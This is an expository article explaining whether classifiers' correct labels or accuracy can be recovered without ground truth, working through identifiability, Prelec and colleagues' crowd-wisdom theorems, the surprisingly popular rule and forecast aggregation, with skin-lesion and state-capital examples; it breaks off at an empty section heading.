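# Can a classifier's correct labels or accuracy be recovered without ground truth?

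## What does it mean to evaluate a classifier without labels?

Label-free evaluation means trying to determine which answers are correct, or how often a source of answers is correct, without an answer key. The source can be a panel of people or a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a central negative result that even with unlimited respondents who all compute their probabilities perfectly, those probabilities are consistent with every possible answer. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) applies the same model to classifiers. A method that recovers the correct answers or the accuracy must therefore use something beyond these probabilities, and methods differ mainly in what they add.

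Suppose a hospital installs a program, trained elsewhere, that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The hospital has no biopsy results for the patients in the photographs, so nobody can check the program's answers.

The program's record elsewhere is weak evidence of how well it will do on new images. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, ran two such programs on 656 images from a new and more diverse collection. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The programs' AUCs fell from 0.88 and 0.92 on data like their training data to 0.56 and 0.67 on the new images. A review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, reports a similar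 drop for the best algorithm in an analysis of a 2019 skin-imaging challenge. The algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies within each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data meant to better reflect clinical variability.

Performance doesn't always drop this much when a classifier moves to a new setting. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* describes a program that performed well on new photographs, and its poorer results were mostly associated with ambiguous cases and a different mix of conditions. But the researchers in all these studies could measure the change because they had labels. A hospital without labels gets a diagnosis for every case whether or not performance has dropped.

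### The basic terms, and one calculation

A lesion's label is its category, here benign or malignant. Ground truth is the correct label, whether or not anyone has observed it. In practice, people have a measurement of it, and measurements vary in quality. In HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions, some diagnoses rest on excision and pathology, and others on a panel's decision or on follow-up. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that 3,611 of the images show biopsy-verified melanomas and moles. Theorists mostly ignore these differences in quality and treat the correct label as a definite fact.

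A feature vector is the list of numbers that describes one input to a classifier. Luo and Liu replace each feature vector in their proofs with a code from a finite list, so that it can serve the same role as a signal in the model of human crowds, where a signal is one respondent's private evidence. Two codes are enough for a small example, one for a lesion with an irregular border and one for a lesion with a regular border.

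Suppose 10% of the lesions seen at a general clinic are malignant. This is the prior, the probability of a label before anyone looks at the features. Suppose also that 90% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones have an irregular border. These are likelihoods, the probabilities of a feature given the label. Among 1,000 lesions, the counts are as follows.

| | Irregular border | Regular border | Total |
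| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All lesions | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of the feature, 27% irregular and 73% regular, which is how often each value occurs when one ignores the labels. The posterior is the probability of a label given the feature, and Bayes' rule computes it from the other quantities:

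P(malignant | irregular) = P(irregular | malignant) × P(malignant) / P(irregular) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.27 = 1/3.

In a referral clinic where half the lesions are malignant and the likelihoods are unchanged, the marginal share of irregular borders rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%. The posterior probability of cancer becomes 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, compared with one in three for the same photograph in the first clinic. This is one way a different mix of conditions can matter even if the photographs of each condition look the same as before.

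Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's label equals the correct one. A crude classifier that calls every irregular lesion malignant and every regular one benign gets 90 + 720 = 810 of 1,000 right in the general clinic, an accuracy of 81%. In the referral clinic it gets 85%. (A program that called everything benign would score 90% in the general clinic while missing every cancer, which is why medical studies often prefer AUC or balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy keeps the mathematics simpler.)

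When several classifiers judge the same item, majority vote takes the label that most of them give. Random forests, a common machine-learning method, combine many decision trees this way. The practice rests on an assumption that Luo and Liu write out. For classifiers f₁ to f_K, an input x and its correct label y, it says that

P(Maj(f₁(x), …, f_K(x)) ≠ y) < 0.5,

so the majority is wrong less than half the time. Their interest is in the items where this fails and a minority of the classifiers is right.

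### One label, one accuracy, or a ranking

"Evaluating without labels" can mean at least three different jobs, and people often run them together.

One goal is to find the correct label of a single item, such as whether a particular hospital patient has cancer. Prelec and colleagues work on this problem, and their method is meant for questions that don't belong to a long series of similar ones, such as a legal or historical dispute.

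It can also mean estimating a classifier's accuracy over a population of items. Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, define the task as taking a trained classifier and a set of unlabelled images and returning an accuracy estimate between 0 and 1. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) similarly aims to minimise the gap between estimated and true performance on the whole data set for models new to the estimator, without using labels or changing the model.

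The last task is to rank several classifiers. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from accuracy estimation, which follows a fixed model across many unlabelled data sets, while ranking compares many models on a single one. Any score that rises and falls with accuracy is enough for a ranking, even if its values are nothing like accuracies.

The correct labels are enough to compute each classifier's accuracy, and the accuracies are enough to rank the classifiers, but neither step works in reverse. From the table above, a doctor can tell that the crude classifier is 81% accurate without seeing any biopsies, but can't tell which 90 of the 270 irregular lesions are malignant. A ranking can also be known when the accuracies are not. Suppose program B copies program A's benign-or-malignant answers but reverses a random tenth of them. If A's accuracy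 is a, B's is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), which is lower than a whenever a is above one half. Someone who assumes that A is right more than half the time therefore knows that A is more accurate than B, but may not know whether A's accuracy is 55% or 95%.

### Why more data may not help

With labels, the uncertainty about a classifier's accuracy is mostly sampling error. If the hospital biopsied 1,000 lesions at random and found the program right on 81%, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points. With 100,000 biopsies, it would be about 0.12 percentage points.

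Without labels there is a second kind of uncertainty, which more data doesn't reduce. Suppose the crude classifier flags 270 of 1,000 lesions as malignant. The table gives one way this could happen. It could also happen if 300 of the lesions are malignant, 60 of them with irregular borders, and 700 are benign, 210 of them with irregular borders. The classifier would again flag the 270 lesions with irregular borders, but it would be right on only 60 + 490 = 550 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 55%. With a million more unlabeled photographs, we could estimate the 27% flag rate more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether the accuracy is 81% or 55%.

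A dermatologist could reasonably reject the second story because malignant lesions have irregular borders more often than benign ones. But that knowledge came from labelled cases, and no one could have learned it from the unlabelled photographs alone.

Econometricians call this a problem of identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the full probability distribution of the observations is known, as if from endless data, and then asking what remains uncertain. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition broad enough to apply here. It starts with the set of all worlds that the assumptions allow. One function maps each world to what an investigator would observe in it, and another maps each world to the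 quantity the investigator wants. The quantity is identifiable from the actual observations if it has the same value in every allowed world that would produce those observations.

To show that something is not identifiable, we therefore only need to give one alternative world, which is a complete probability model that yields the same observations but a different correct label or accuracy. For example, the 55% story is an alternative world to the 81% story.

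Suppose two raters judge 1,000 lesions as benign or malignant and give opposite answers on every one. Exactly one of them is right on each lesion, so their accuracies add up to 100% and average exactly 50%. But the first rater's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, and more lesions with the same pattern wouldn't narrow that range. If the raters instead always agree, their accuracies must be equal, but the shared value can still be anything from 0 to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, whereas two who fully agree could be.

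Swapping labels is a common way to construct cases where the unlabelled data stay the same but the correct answers change. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) imagine a program that learns to tell images of the digits 0 and 1 apart, after which the definitions of 0 and 1 are swapped. The unlabelled images are the same as before, but every answer that used to be right is now wrong.

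This problem also occurs in less artificial settings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies the use of statistical models to correct errors made by large language models, the programs behind chatbots, when they classify items. In one simulated setting, the true share of positive items was 30%, and the statistical model was not identified without labels. Its estimate was 30 percentage points too high, pulled towards the 70% that would be correct if the labels were swapped.

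Data can sometimes narrow a classifier's accuracy to a range without identifying its exact value. Suppose the hospital has biopsies for 200 of 1,000 lesions and the program is right on 180 of them. The other 800 answers could all be wrong or all be right, so accuracy on the thousand lies between 18% and 98%. Manski calls such a range an identified set. Adding ten times as many patients won't narrow it if the hospital still biopsies a fifth of the lesions and the program is right on the same share of those. Doctors usually biopsy the lesions that worry them, so the program may not do equally well on the rest. If the doctors had picked the 200 at random, equal accuracy would be a fair guess. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but fewer people have reason to believe the results. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

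### What a label-free method can observe

Besides assumptions, what shrinks the set of surviving worlds is richer observation. Label-free methods work with some combination of the following.

- The inputs themselves. Photographs can show that the new hospital uses another camera or sees other kinds of lesion, and they fix the marginal distribution of the features. They contain no diagnoses. As Steinhardt and Liang put it, nobody observes the probability of a label given the input, so without assumptions it could be anything.
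- Confidences. Most classifiers attach a probability to each possible label, in effect a posterior computed from their training. These numbers would be very useful if they were calibrated, meaning that among items given confidence c, a share c is classified correctly. But Kiyasseh and colleagues point out that checking the effect of a calibration method on new data would itself require labels. Deng and colleagues also look at how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, since a program can be confident and still put nearly everything into one or two of them.
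- Several classifiers' outputs on the same items. Patterns of agreement rule out some combinations of accuracies, as they do for the two raters. Some methods go further and grade classifiers by how often they agree, for which they need an assumption about how the errors of different classifiers are related.
- Predictions about others. Prelec and colleagues ask each respondent to predict how other people will answer, as well as to answer. A vote reflects only the evidence that the respondent received. A prediction about other people's votes also draws on what the respondent thinks would happen in worlds that may not be the actual one. Ordinary classifiers have no such expectations to report, so Luo and Liu train additional models to produce a substitute.
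- Labelled data from elsewhere, such as the photographs and biopsies on which the program was trained. Deng and Zheng include a labelled training set in their definition of the task. Old labels help only if something carries over to the new place, and one has to know what. Between the two clinics in the example the likelihoods carried over and the posterior did not, so a doctor who brought the old one-in-three figure to the referral clinic would be badly wrong about a lesion whose chance of being malignant is 82%.

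## Why do answer shares and posteriors leave the correct answer open?

Prelec and colleagues' Theorem 1 proves a negative result about people's answers and their confidence in those answers, the two things that are easiest to collect without an answer key.

In their model, a question has m possible answers, a₁ to aₘ, and one of them, a∗, is correct. Each respondent receives one of n signals, s₁ to sₙ. Given the correct answer, respondents' signals are drawn independently from a single distribution, p(sₖ | a∗). All respondents know the joint distribution of signals and answers, including a prior p(aᵢ) that reflects common knowledge, but they don't know which answer is correct. Each uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior p(aᵢ | sₖ).

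Suppose an analyst knows how often each signal occurred, p(sₖ | a∗), and the posterior that goes with every signal, but not which answer a∗ produced those shares. A poll of votes and confidences could not provide more than this, since respondents compute both from their signals. According to Theorem 1, no algorithm that relies only on these two sets of numbers can deduce a∗.

### The proof

For any answer aᵢ, right or wrong, the aim is to build an alternative world q in which aᵢ is correct and the analyst sees exactly the same numbers.

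A world here is a table of probabilities with a row for each answer and a column for each signal. The posteriors in the new world have to match the observed ones, so

q(aⱼ | sₖ) = p(aⱼ | sₖ) for every answer aⱼ and signal sₖ.

This fixes the proportions within each column but not the column totals. Those totals are the signal prior, how often each signal occurs averaged over all possible answers. Set them to

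q(sₖ) = C × p(sₖ | a∗) / p(aᵢ | sₖ),

where C is whatever number makes the totals add up to 1. In other words, 1/C is the sum of p(sₖ | a∗) / p(aᵢ | sₖ) over all the signals.

To get the row for aᵢ, multiply each column total by the posterior for aᵢ. The posterior cancels:

q(aᵢ, sₖ) = p(aᵢ | sₖ) × C × p(sₖ | a∗) / p(aᵢ | sₖ) = C × p(sₖ | a∗).

Now add up the row. The shares p(sₖ | a∗) sum to 1, so q(aᵢ) = C, which means that C is also the prior probability of aᵢ in the new world. Dividing the row by its total gives

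q(sₖ | aᵢ) = C × p(sₖ | a∗) / C = p(sₖ | a∗).

So if aᵢ is correct in world q, every signal occurs as often as the analyst observed, and the people who receive it hold the posteriors that the analyst observed. Since aᵢ could be any answer, every answer has such a world. If aᵢ is a∗, the formula returns the true world, but the analyst cannot distinguish it from the others.

Theorem 1 is a stronger result than the one about swapped labels because the correct answer changes while the reports stay the same. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" would change the reports the analyst sees, since a respondent who was 80% sure of "yes" would become 80% sure of "no".

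### Philadelphia and Columbia

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). When they asked 33 people at MIT, the majority got Columbia right and Philadelphia wrong, and the people who voted yes were about as confident as the people who voted no.

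Poor reasoning could explain the Philadelphia result. To rule this out, the paper models each question with respondents who all reason perfectly. Each respondent receives one of two signals and votes the way it points. In both models, two thirds of respondents vote yes, each yes voter is 2/3 confident, and each no voter is 5/6 confident.

Suppose the analyst tries out "no" as the correct answer. People with a yes signal give "no" a probability of 1/3, and people with a no signal give it 5/6. The ratios in the formula are

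- yes signal: (2/3) / (1/3) = 2
- no signal: (1/3) / (5/6) = 2/5

They add up to 12/5, so C = 5/12. The signal prior for a yes signal is 2 × 5/12 = 5/6, and the prior probability that "no" is correct is 5/12.

If the analyst tries "yes" instead, the ratios are (2/3) / (2/3) = 1 and (1/3) / (1/6) = 2. They add up to 3, so C = 1/3. A yes signal and the answer "yes" now each have a prior of 1/3.

These are the two models in the paper, the first for Philadelphia and the second for Columbia. The full tables follow, in 36ths.

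| | Philadelphia, yes signal | Philadelphia, no signal | Columbia, yes signal | Columbia, no signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" is correct | 20 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| "No" is correct | 10 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

In both models, the yes-signal column splits 2 to 1 in favour of "yes" and the no-signal column splits 5 to 1 in favour of "no", so the confidences are the same. The votes are also the same, because the row for the correct answer is 10 to 5 for Philadelphia and 8 to 4 for Columbia. The models differ in the other row. 20 out of 21 people would have voted yes if Philadelphia had been the capital, but only one in six would have if Columbia had not been. Nobody can observe that row, because it describes how people would have voted if the other answer were correct.

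Majority vote picks "yes" on both questions and is wrong about Philadelphia. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gives "yes" 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and "no" 1/3 × 5/6 = 5/18, so it makes the same mistake. Choosing the answer whose supporters are more confident gives "no" both times, which is wrong about Columbia. Averaging everyone's probability for "yes" gives 1/2.

Any rule that uses only these votes and confidences receives the same inputs for both questions. If the rule is deterministic, it gives both the same answer and gets one wrong, because their correct answers differ. If it picks "yes" at random with probability r, it is right about Columbia with probability r and about Philadelphia with probability 1 − r, which can't both be above one half.

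The same thing happens with more than two answers. Prelec and colleagues describe three equally likely coins. Coin A lands heads two thirds of the time, B lands tails two thirds of the time, and C is fair. Someone picks C, and each respondent sees one toss. Half see heads and give A, B and C probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3. The other half see tails and give 2/9, 4/9 and 1/3. The analyst can't infer from this even split that C was picked, because they don't know which coin is fair. Applying the formula to A gives a world where the priors are 8/27, 10/27 and 9/27, A is fair, B lands heads a fifth of the time and C lands heads a third of the time. Tossing A in that world produces the same reports as tossing C in the original one.

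### What a known prior would add

The construction works because nothing the analyst observes fixes the signal prior. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, state the general relation behind this. In the notation used here, it is

p(sₖ | aᵢ) = p(sₖ) × p(aᵢ | sₖ) / p(aᵢ).

The proof of Theorem 1 reverses this by solving for the signal prior from the observed shares. A solution exists for every candidate answer.

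However, each solution requires a different prior over the answers, so an analyst who knew the real prior could check which solution fits. In the Philadelphia model, the prior for "yes" is 7/12. "Yes" could be correct only if its prior were 1/3, so "yes" must be wrong.

For a question with two answers, this check works whenever the signals carry any information. The prior required for an answer, C, is the harmonic mean of the probabilities that respondents give it (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). A harmonic mean is never more than the ordinary average, and the ordinary averages for "yes" and "no" add up to 1. So the two required priors add up to less than 1 unless everyone holds the same posterior. In the example they are 5/12 and 1/3, which add up to 3/4, so no single prior can satisfy both.

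Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give the formula for combining the forecasts of N people with independent signals when the prior is known. Written in odds, it is

final odds = (product of everyone's odds) / (prior odds)ᴺ⁻¹.

The division is needed because each person's posterior already contains the prior, so multiplying N posteriors counts the prior N times. The correction can be very large. Suppose 20 of 30 respondents vote yes and 10 vote no, with the confidences above. Under the Philadelphia prior, the combined odds are about 160,000 to 1 against "yes". Under the Columbia prior, the same 30 reports give odds of about 58 million to 1 in favour of "yes".

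Ordinary voting does not correct for knowledge that voters share. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to guess the prices of 90 artworks. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the professionals' shared knowledge that expensive works are rare, which a vote counts again for each person.

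Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) argue in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that asking people for their prior is neither meaningful nor feasible, because respondents already have their private information by the time anyone asks. In their view the prior is an "as-if" assumption, so people may never have held it. The surprisingly popular rule avoids this problem by asking respondents to predict other people's answers.

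### When the theorem applies

Assuming unlimited respondents makes the result stronger, because an analyst with a finite sample has only noisy estimates of the same numbers and can't deduce more from them.

Perfect reasoning is a more debatable assumption. Prelec and colleagues argue that a method that fails with ideal respondents will probably fail with real ones. This claim seems plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Real people make mistakes, which might depend on the truth in ways that an ideal respondent's reports don't. If people tended to hesitate more when they were wrong, for example, their hesitation would be a clue. But the analyst would have to know about this tendency, probably from questions with known answers.

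The model also assumes that signals are independent once the answer is fixed. Without this assumption, forecasts can be even less informative. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, two experts each receive a signal that is uninformative on its own, but the answer is 0 if the signals match and 1 if they differ. Both experts always forecast 50%, so their forecasts give no information about the answer, although anyone who saw both signals would know it.

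The formula for q(sₖ) divides by p(aᵢ | sₖ), so every signal that actually occurs must also give aᵢ a nonzero probability. If a signal's posterior for aᵢ is zero, its entry in the row for aᵢ is zero in every world with these posteriors, and nobody could receive that signal if aᵢ were correct. So if even one respondent receives it, aᵢ is wrong.

With more than two possible answers, answer shares and posteriors may rule out some answers without identifying the correct one. In one example in the supplement to the Nature paper, a signal gives three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0. If anyone has that signal, the third answer cannot be correct. The first two both remain possible as long as every signal that occurs gives each of them a nonzero probability.

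Among ideal respondents, then, a forecast of 0% or 100% is always right, and Arieli and colleagues advise always following it. Certainty from real respondents deserves less trust. Prelec and colleagues warned their participants that overconfidence was a common mistake.

An answer with a posterior close to zero can still be correct, but only in worlds where its prior was low enough. Each ratio in the sum for 1/C is at most 1/C, so the prior for aᵢ can't be more than p(aᵢ | sₖ) / p(sₖ | a∗) for any signal sₖ that occurs. If a tenth of respondents give "yes" one chance in a thousand, "yes" can only be correct if its prior was 1% or less. An analyst who finds such a low prior hard to believe has a good reason to reject "yes", but that reason doesn't come from the reports.

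The theorem also covers only a finite list of signals. With a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral, which can be infinite. C would then have to be zero, so no alternative world exists even though nobody is certain. This happens, for example, when the distribution of posteriors for a two-answer question, averaged over both answers, is uniform between 0 and 1. The exception is probably not much use in practice, because it depends on how many people hold beliefs extremely close to 0 or 1, which a finite sample can't establish.

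### More forecasters, and no better forecast

Economists have studied the same problem as one of combining forecasts. *Identifiable information structures* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2020) defines an information structure as the joint distribution of the correct answers and the signals. A structure is identifiable if someone who doesn't know it can still determine the correct answer from the distribution of forecasts. The paper characterises the identifiable structures and gives a method for finding the answer in the finite case.

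For a yes-or-no question with finitely many signals, the proof of Theorem 1 shows that the property holds only if some respondents have conclusive evidence against the wrong answer, whichever answer is correct. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from this line of work that, without strong assumptions about the signals, people's beliefs about the answer generally don't reveal it, even if there are infinitely many people.

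*Robust Forecast Aggregation* contains a stronger negative result. It starts from an example much like Philadelphia and Columbia. Three quarters of the experts forecast a 75% chance that the answer is 1, and the rest forecast 25%. These forecasts could arise if the prior for 1 was 1/2 and the answer is 1, or if the prior was 7/10 and the answer is 0.

Now suppose an aggregator, the person combining the forecasts, knows both worlds and knows that the first has probability 3/8 and the second 5/8. The probability of getting these forecasts and the answer being 1 is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16. The probability of getting these forecasts and the answer being 0 is 5/8 × 3/10 = 3/16. So the aggregator should forecast 50%, even though three quarters of a huge crowd of perfect reasoners forecast 75%.

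The aggregator can sometimes identify the correct answer in this example. If the second world is the real one and the answer is 1, then 27 out of 28 experts forecast 75%, which never happens in the first world. To remove this exception, the researchers add a third world where 27 out of 28 experts forecast 75% and the answer is 0. The third world also has a case where the forecasts reveal the answer, so they add a fourth, and so on. With a long enough chain of worlds and forecasts close enough to 50%, such cases become rare.

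The damage can be measured by regret, which is the aggregator's expected squared error minus that of someone who knows the information structure and sees all the signals. Ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50% guarantees a regret of at most 1/4. As the number of experts grows, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee approaches the same 1/4.

With only two independent experts, the guarantee is far better. An aggregator who uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior, and then applies the formula above, never has a regret of more than 0.0260. No method can guarantee less than about 0.0225. More experts make the guarantee worse because regret compares the aggregator with someone who knows the prior. That person can learn the answer from a large crowd, while an aggregator who doesn't know the prior may learn almost nothing.

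### How often a rule can still be right

These results all concern what a method can guarantee. A method with no guarantee may still be right most of the time if the conditions under which it works are more common than those under which it fails.

Suppose half of an analyst's questions follow the Philadelphia model and half follow the Columbia model. The pattern of two thirds voting yes with those confidences appears in 5/12 of the Philadelphia-type questions, where the correct answer is always "no", and in 1/3 of the Columbia-type questions, where it is always "yes". When the analyst sees this pattern, the majority's "yes" is therefore wrong five times out of nine. If Columbia-type questions are three times as common as Philadelphia-type ones, the majority is right 12 times out of 17, or about 71%.

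Prelec and colleagues simulated this calculation on a larger scale. They drew two-answer worlds at random, with every prior and every pair of signal frequencies equally likely, and excluded worlds where both signals would lead to the same vote. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time. Majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, but majorities of 55% did little better than chance.

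In this model, an answer is wrong if it would have received a larger share of the votes in the other world. A random draw puts that other share above 55% much more often than above 90%, so an answer with 55% of the votes is more likely to be wrong than one with 90%. The weakness of narrow majorities therefore didn't come from small samples.

The figure of 86% depends on how the researchers drew the worlds. The choice of questions had a similar effect in one of their experiments with real people. They used pilot surveys to put together a set of 80 true-or-false trivia questions, with 39 that the majority got right, 39 that it got wrong and 2 that ended in a tie. Majority vote was therefore about as accurate as a coin toss on those questions in the pilots, but it could have looked excellent or terrible with other questions from the same quizzes. The researchers needed the answer key to select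 the questions this way.

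## What does it add to know how others are expected to answer?

To predict other people's answers, someone who isn't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania has to consider how people would vote if it were and how they would vote if it weren't. The analyst can therefore use the prediction to learn something about how people would have voted if the true answer were different.

Prelec and colleagues use these second-order predictions in a simple rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer. This is the answer that receives more votes than respondents predicted on average.

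In the Philadelphia model, 20/21 of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 2/3 vote yes if it isn't. A yes voter gives the first possibility a probability of 2/3, so they predict that the share of yes votes will be

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

A no voter gives it a probability of only 1/6 and predicts

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7.

In the Columbia model the two shares are 2/3 and 1/6, and the same calculation gives predictions of 1/2 and 1/4.

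| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| No voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but different predictions, and the rule gets both right. MIT respondents behaved much like the models. On Philadelphia, yes voters thought almost everyone would agree with them, while no voters expected to be in the minority. On Columbia, the two groups' predictions were roughly symmetric.

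### The proof for two answers

If a question has two possible answers and not everyone votes for the correct one, respondents on average underestimate the correct answer's share of the votes (Theorem 2). The theorem uses the same model as Theorem 1. Each respondent votes for the correct answer if their posterior for it is above some cutoff, and for the other answer if it is below. With a cutoff of 1/2, people vote for the answer they think is more likely, but the proof works for other cutoffs too.

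The first step is to show that a∗ gets more votes in the actual world than it would get if b were correct. Write v∗ for a vote for a∗. By Bayes' rule,

p(v∗ | a∗) / p(v∗ | b) = (odds of a∗ given v∗) / (prior odds of a∗).

Everyone who votes for a∗ has a posterior above c, so p(a∗ | v∗) is above c. By the same reasoning, the probability of a∗ given a vote for b is below c. The prior p(a∗) is a weighted average of these two probabilities, so it is lower than p(a∗ | v∗). The ratio is therefore greater than 1.

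Now consider someone whose posterior for a∗ is r. They predict that the share of votes for a∗ will be

r × p(v∗ | a∗) + (1 − r) × p(v∗ | b).

This is an average of the actual share and a lower one. It can't be more than the actual share, and it equals the actual share only if r = 1. People who vote for b are not certain of a∗, so their predictions are too low, and nobody's prediction is too high. The average prediction is therefore too low for a∗ and too high for b, which proves the theorem. (Somebody also has to vote for the correct answer, because a unanimous vote that everyone expected surprises no one.)

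The second step still works if people reason less carefully, for example if everyone predicts the votes in whichever world they find more likely and ignores the other. People who vote for the correct answer then predict its share accurately, and the rest underestimate it. Respondents who find the task too hard and guess 50% do some harm, because they pull the average prediction towards 50% and make the rule behave more like majority vote.

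### Recovering the signal prior

The surprisingly popular rule never calculates the signal prior, the quantity that votes and posteriors leave open. But the predictions are enough to work it out. Let p(sⱼ | sₖ) be the probability that someone with signal sₖ gives to another respondent having signal sⱼ. It is

p(sⱼ | sₖ) = Σᵢ p(sⱼ | aᵢ) × p(aᵢ | sₖ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

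The supplement to the 2017 paper prints this formula with an extra factor of p(aᵢ) in each term. This must be a mistake, because the posterior already includes the prior. With the extra factor, a Philadelphia yes voter's predictions for the two signals would add up to 19/36 instead of 1. The paper's worked examples and its proof of Theorem 2 use the correct version.

*General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom* (Prelec and McCoy, 2022) also gives the correct formula. It proves that ideal respondents' posteriors and their predictions about other people's signals are together enough to reconstruct the whole model and identify the correct answer. The 2017 paper had supported this claim only with an example.

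Their proof arranges the predictions in a matrix with a row for each signal a respondent might have. Suppose we draw a respondent's signal from the signal prior, and then draw a second respondent's signal from the first one's predictions. The second signal also follows the signal prior, because before anyone knows the answer, both respondents are in the same position. In symbols,

p(sⱼ) = Σₖ p(sₖ) × p(sⱼ | sₖ).

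A distribution that a matrix leaves unchanged in this way is called its stationary distribution. There is only one if every signal has a nonzero probability given any other, which is true when at least one answer is possible under all the signals.

For Philadelphia, let x be the prior probability of a yes signal. Then x = 6/7 × x + 5/7 × (1 − x), so x = 5/6. For Columbia, x = 1/2 × x + 1/4 × (1 − x), so x = 1/3. These are the column totals in the two original tables. The analyst multiplies each total by the posteriors to fill in the rest of each table, including the row that nobody could observe. The analyst then looks for the row where two thirds of people have a yes signal, which is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia.

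The same matrix explains why the simple rule works here. Applying it once to the actual vote shares gives the average prediction. For Philadelphia, this moves the yes share from 67% to 81%. Applying it again gives 83.0%, and further applications approach the signal prior of 83.3%. The average prediction therefore lies between the actual share and the prior share, so if an answer's actual share exceeds its average prediction, it also exceeds its prior share.

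### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, more than one can get more votes than predicted, so the rule may not select a single answer. Theorem 3 instead uses a prediction-normalized vote, which is an answer's actual share of the votes divided by its prior share.

To calculate the prior share, note that the probability of one respondent having signal sᵢ and another having sₖ doesn't depend on which of them we consider first. So

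p(sᵢ) = p(sₖ) × p(sᵢ | sₖ) / p(sₖ | sᵢ).

The p(sᵢ) add up to 1, so the sum of the ratios p(sᵢ | sₖ) / p(sₖ | sᵢ) over all i is 1/p(sₖ). Multiplying the votes for answer k by this sum gives the normalized vote. For Philadelphia, "yes" gets (2/3) / (5/6) = 0.8 and "no" gets (1/3) / (1/6) = 2. For Columbia, "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0.5.

By Bayes' rule, the normalized vote for answer k equals p(a∗ | sₖ) / p(a∗), so it is highest for the answer chosen by the people who gave the correct answer the highest probability. But these people might not have voted for the correct answer. Theorem 3 rules this out by further assuming that there are as many signals as answers, that each signal leads to a vote for a different answer, and that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

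Chen and colleagues give an example where the assumption fails. There are three equally likely signals, which lead to the following posteriors.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Signal 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Signal 3 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

People with each signal vote for the answer of the same number, but those who vote for answer 1 give it a lower probability than the other voters do. If answer 1 is correct, the votes for answers 1, 2 and 3 split about 31%, 35% and 34%. The prior shares are all one third, so answer 2 has the highest normalized vote.

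Picking the answer whose average probability most exceeds someone's expectation doesn't work either. When answer 1 is correct, respondents give it an average probability of 43.1%, and they give answer 2 an average of 27.4%. Someone with signal 1 expects these averages to be 42.9% and 24.8%, so answer 2 exceeds their expectation by more. Someone with signal 2 expects 43.4% for answer 1, so the correct answer falls below their expectation.

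The three coins from the previous section show how richer reports can solve such problems. Someone picked coin C, which is fair. Respondents who saw heads predict that 29/54 of the others, about 54%, also saw heads. Those who saw tails predict that 25/54, about 46%, saw heads. From these predictions, the analyst can calculate the prior probability of heads, which is 1/2. Combining this prior with the posteriors gives heads-to-tails ratios of 2 to 1 for A, 1 to 2 for B and 1 to 1 for C. Half of the respondents report heads, so the coin must be C.

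In the world where A is the fair coin, people who saw heads instead predict about 38%, and people who saw tails predict about 31%. An analyst who has the predictions can therefore tell the two worlds apart.

But this method requires respondents to report their signals separately from their beliefs about the answer. That's easy with coins, but for a legal dispute or a skin lesion, it is much less clear what list of signals the analyst should offer. Chen and colleagues point out that if respondents understood the signals well enough to do this, the analyst could simply ask them how often each signal occurs under each answer.

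### Two respondents and two equations

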